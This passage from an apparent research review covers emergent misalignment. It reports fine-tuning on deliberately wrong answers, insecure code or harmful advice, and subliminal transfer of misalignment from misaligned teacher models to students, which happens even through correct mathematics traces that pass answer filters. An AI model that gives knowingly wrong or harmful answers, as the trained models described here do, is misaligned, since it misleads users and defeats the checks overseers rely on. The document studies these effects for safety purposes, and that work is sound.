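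They tested this further by teaching the model one false claim at a time, such as that Britain voted to stay in the European Union. They produced the training data in two ways, either telling the model writing the answers to be incorrect and never admit it, or describing to it a world in which the claim was true. The first method caused more misalignment for 11 of 12 claims, and models that kept a stronger internal preference for the truth tended to be more misaligned.

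Another possible explanation for the difference is that the model trained on answers it had written itself, and in one version it had been told to be deliberately wrong. Those answers may have carried some of that role into training even after the researchers removed the instructions. Wang and colleagues raise a similar possibility about their own wrong answers. They also found misalignment in o3-mini after reinforcement learning that rewarded inaccurate answers, so the effect doesn't require a writer told to be wrong, although that training still rewarded being wrong consistently.

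### Do accidental errors act like deliberate ones?

A direct test would compare training on sincere mistakes with training on equally wrong deliberate ones, using the same problems. Both explanations suggest that sincere mistakes would do less harm. A competent teacher's slip in otherwise sound algebra is weak evidence of a dishonest character. A small student may also be unable to detect the error, in which case it isn't learning to produce steps it can identify as wrong. The risk could be greater when a strong student trains on a weak teacher's traces, because it can detect more of the errors.

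The effect also depends on the share of wrong answers. Wang and colleagues mixed correct and subtly wrong health advice and found mild misalignment once a quarter of the answers were wrong. With insecure code, misalignment appeared only once three quarters were wrong. The toxic persona feature became more active when only 5% of the data was bad, before any misaligned answers appeared in the tests. They did not report these thresholds for mathematics. When they trained on ordinary human-written data, broad misalignment appeared only if the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned.

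Studies of wrong-answer training have mostly measured ability, which can stay intact while behaviour gets worse. The benchmarks that Yu and colleagues used cover mathematics, science, general knowledge and programming, so their results don't rule out a change in honesty or in willingness to cause harm. There is reason to expect any such change to be small, because the teacher's traces were attempts at correct answers and the students became more accurate, whereas the models in *Knowingly Wrong* learned to give wrong answers. Chandra and colleagues' students may be more at risk, since some trained on solutions with invented formulas at every step. Asking the existing students the same unrelated questions would be an easy way to find out.

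### How reliably does the effect appear in small models?

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, fine-tuned 12 open models of 4 to 671 billion parameters on insecure code and compared each with a copy trained on secure code. Only two, both with more than 200 billion parameters, became misaligned in both training runs. Three others did so in one run. Larger models were more susceptible, with medical data as well as with code.

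Other kinds of data do misalign small models. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on harmful responses to medical, financial and sports questions. Llama-3.1-8B then gave misaligned responses 52% of the time on average and OLMo-3-7B 47%, though the tests covered the same three subjects as the training data. Small models may be less affected by insecure code because they don't recognise it as bad, which would fit the disbelief explanation, but neither experiment tested this.

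The form of the data also has a large effect. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports that switching the same content between an advice format and a coding format sharply reduced misalignment. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to realign a misaligned model almost at once, but a difference in response length largely explained the change. Results from short wrong solutions may therefore not carry over to long reasoning traces.

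The amount of training also matters. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of each model during training and found that misalignment usually appeared after the model had learned most of the task. Stopping just before it appeared preserved 93% of the task learning on average. This may be relevant to distillation, where researchers often make many passes through a small dataset. Tian and colleagues, for example, made 20 passes through their wrong-answer traces.

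### Correct traces from a misaligned teacher

Bad behaviour could still spread through traces even if every error were removed. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues showed that a student model can pick up a teacher model's trait from text unrelated to that trait. For example, a student trained on number sequences from a teacher that preferred owls came to prefer owls too. Students also became misaligned after training on a misaligned teacher's chain-of-thought traces.

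Askin and colleagues tested this with mathematics. They made Llama-3.1-8B teachers misaligned by training them on harmful medical or sports responses, then had them solve 7,500 problems from MATH. Another model removed incoherent or misaligned solutions. The students were copies of the original Llama model, which gave misaligned responses to medical and sports questions 6.7% of the time. The table compares students trained on the mathematics problems with students trained on a broad set of harmless requests.

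| Training method | Misaligned after harmless requests (%) | Misaligned after mathematics (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the teacher's text | 57.6 | 25.6 |
| On-policy distillation | 67.2 | 24.5 |
| Matching all the teacher's token probabilities | 71.5 | 31.8 |

The teachers gave misaligned responses 83.3% of the time. Students trained on mathematics picked up less of their teachers' behaviour than students trained on the harmless requests, although they had more than six times as many examples. Askin and colleagues think solving a mathematics problem gives a misaligned model fewer chances to behave differently from an aligned one.

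The filter in this experiment checked for misalignment but not for correct answers. In another test, the researchers used 2,000 MATH problems with reference solutions known to be correct, and trained students to match the misaligned teacher's probabilities at each token. These students gave misaligned responses 21.8% of the time, compared with 28.0% when the teacher wrote the solutions. Filtering out wrong answers can't prevent this, because students learn the misaligned behaviour from the teacher's probabilities, even when every token in the text is right.

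Askin and colleagues used a form of reverse KL for their on-policy distillation, and it did not block the transfer of misalignment either, although reverse KL delayed the transfer of rare list errors in Li, Jiang and colleagues' work. On the harmless requests, removing the student's misaligned text before each update made almost no difference. Askin and colleagues conclude that the teacher shifts the student's behaviour broadly, instead of reinforcing a few bad responses that the student already writes.

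Useful abilities can spread in the same way. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), researchers trained a student on a skilled teacher's answers to unrelated instructions, after removing anything about spelling or counting letters. The student became better at counting letters.

### Why a shared base model matters

Cloud and colleagues explain the effect by the teacher and student having started from the same parameters. A simple linear model shows the idea. Suppose the student's output for an input x is w · x, and fine-tuning has changed the teacher's weights to w + δ. Their outputs differ by δ · x. If the student takes a small training step to reduce the squared difference, its weights change in proportion to

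(δ · x)x

The dot product of this change with δ is (δ · x)², which is never negative. So the student moves towards the teacher or stays where it is, whatever the input. If the weights that change also affect the trait, imitating the teacher on mathematics can shift the trait as well. Language models aren't linear, but this holds approximately when the teacher and student have similar parameters, as two copies of one base model do.

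Transfer is much stronger when teacher and student share a base model, but it can occur without one. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) used number sequences to pass animal preferences between versions of Pythia-160M, a model with 160 million parameters. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students ended up with a stronger preference than any control student, and the median increase among them was 35 percentage points. When the two models had different starting weights and saw their pretraining data in a different order, this happened in only 19% of runs, with a median increase of 0.8 points.

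Some experiments have found little or no transfer. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that transfer disappeared when they trained all of a model's weights instead of using LoRA. Transfer also depended on the prompt. One Qwen2.5-7B student named wolves in 50% of its answers when tested with the system prompt used in training, but in only 13% without it, close to the 9% it gave before training. Llama 3.1 showed no transfer. However, Tang and colleagues found transfer in Pythia-160M even when they trained all the weights. Askin and colleagues' results with Llama-3.1-8B also show that a model that doesn't pass on an animal preference through numbers can still be susceptible to other traits.

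The risk is therefore likely to be highest when a model learns from its own earlier versions, as in STaR, or from a teacher built on the same base. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* argues that companies may pass values from one generation of models to the next this way when they reuse traces kept only because the answers were right. It suggests that developers will probably be able to correct specific, easily noticed behaviours with new training data, but that more general attitudes could be harder to change.

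The same process can also repair a model. When Askin and colleagues trained misaligned students with an aligned teacher, the students went back to behaving almost as they had originally. This worked even when the training text was the harmful data that had misaligned them, as long as the students learned to match the aligned teacher's probabilities. For Llama-3.1-8B, the rate of misaligned responses fell from 75.3% to 3.3%.
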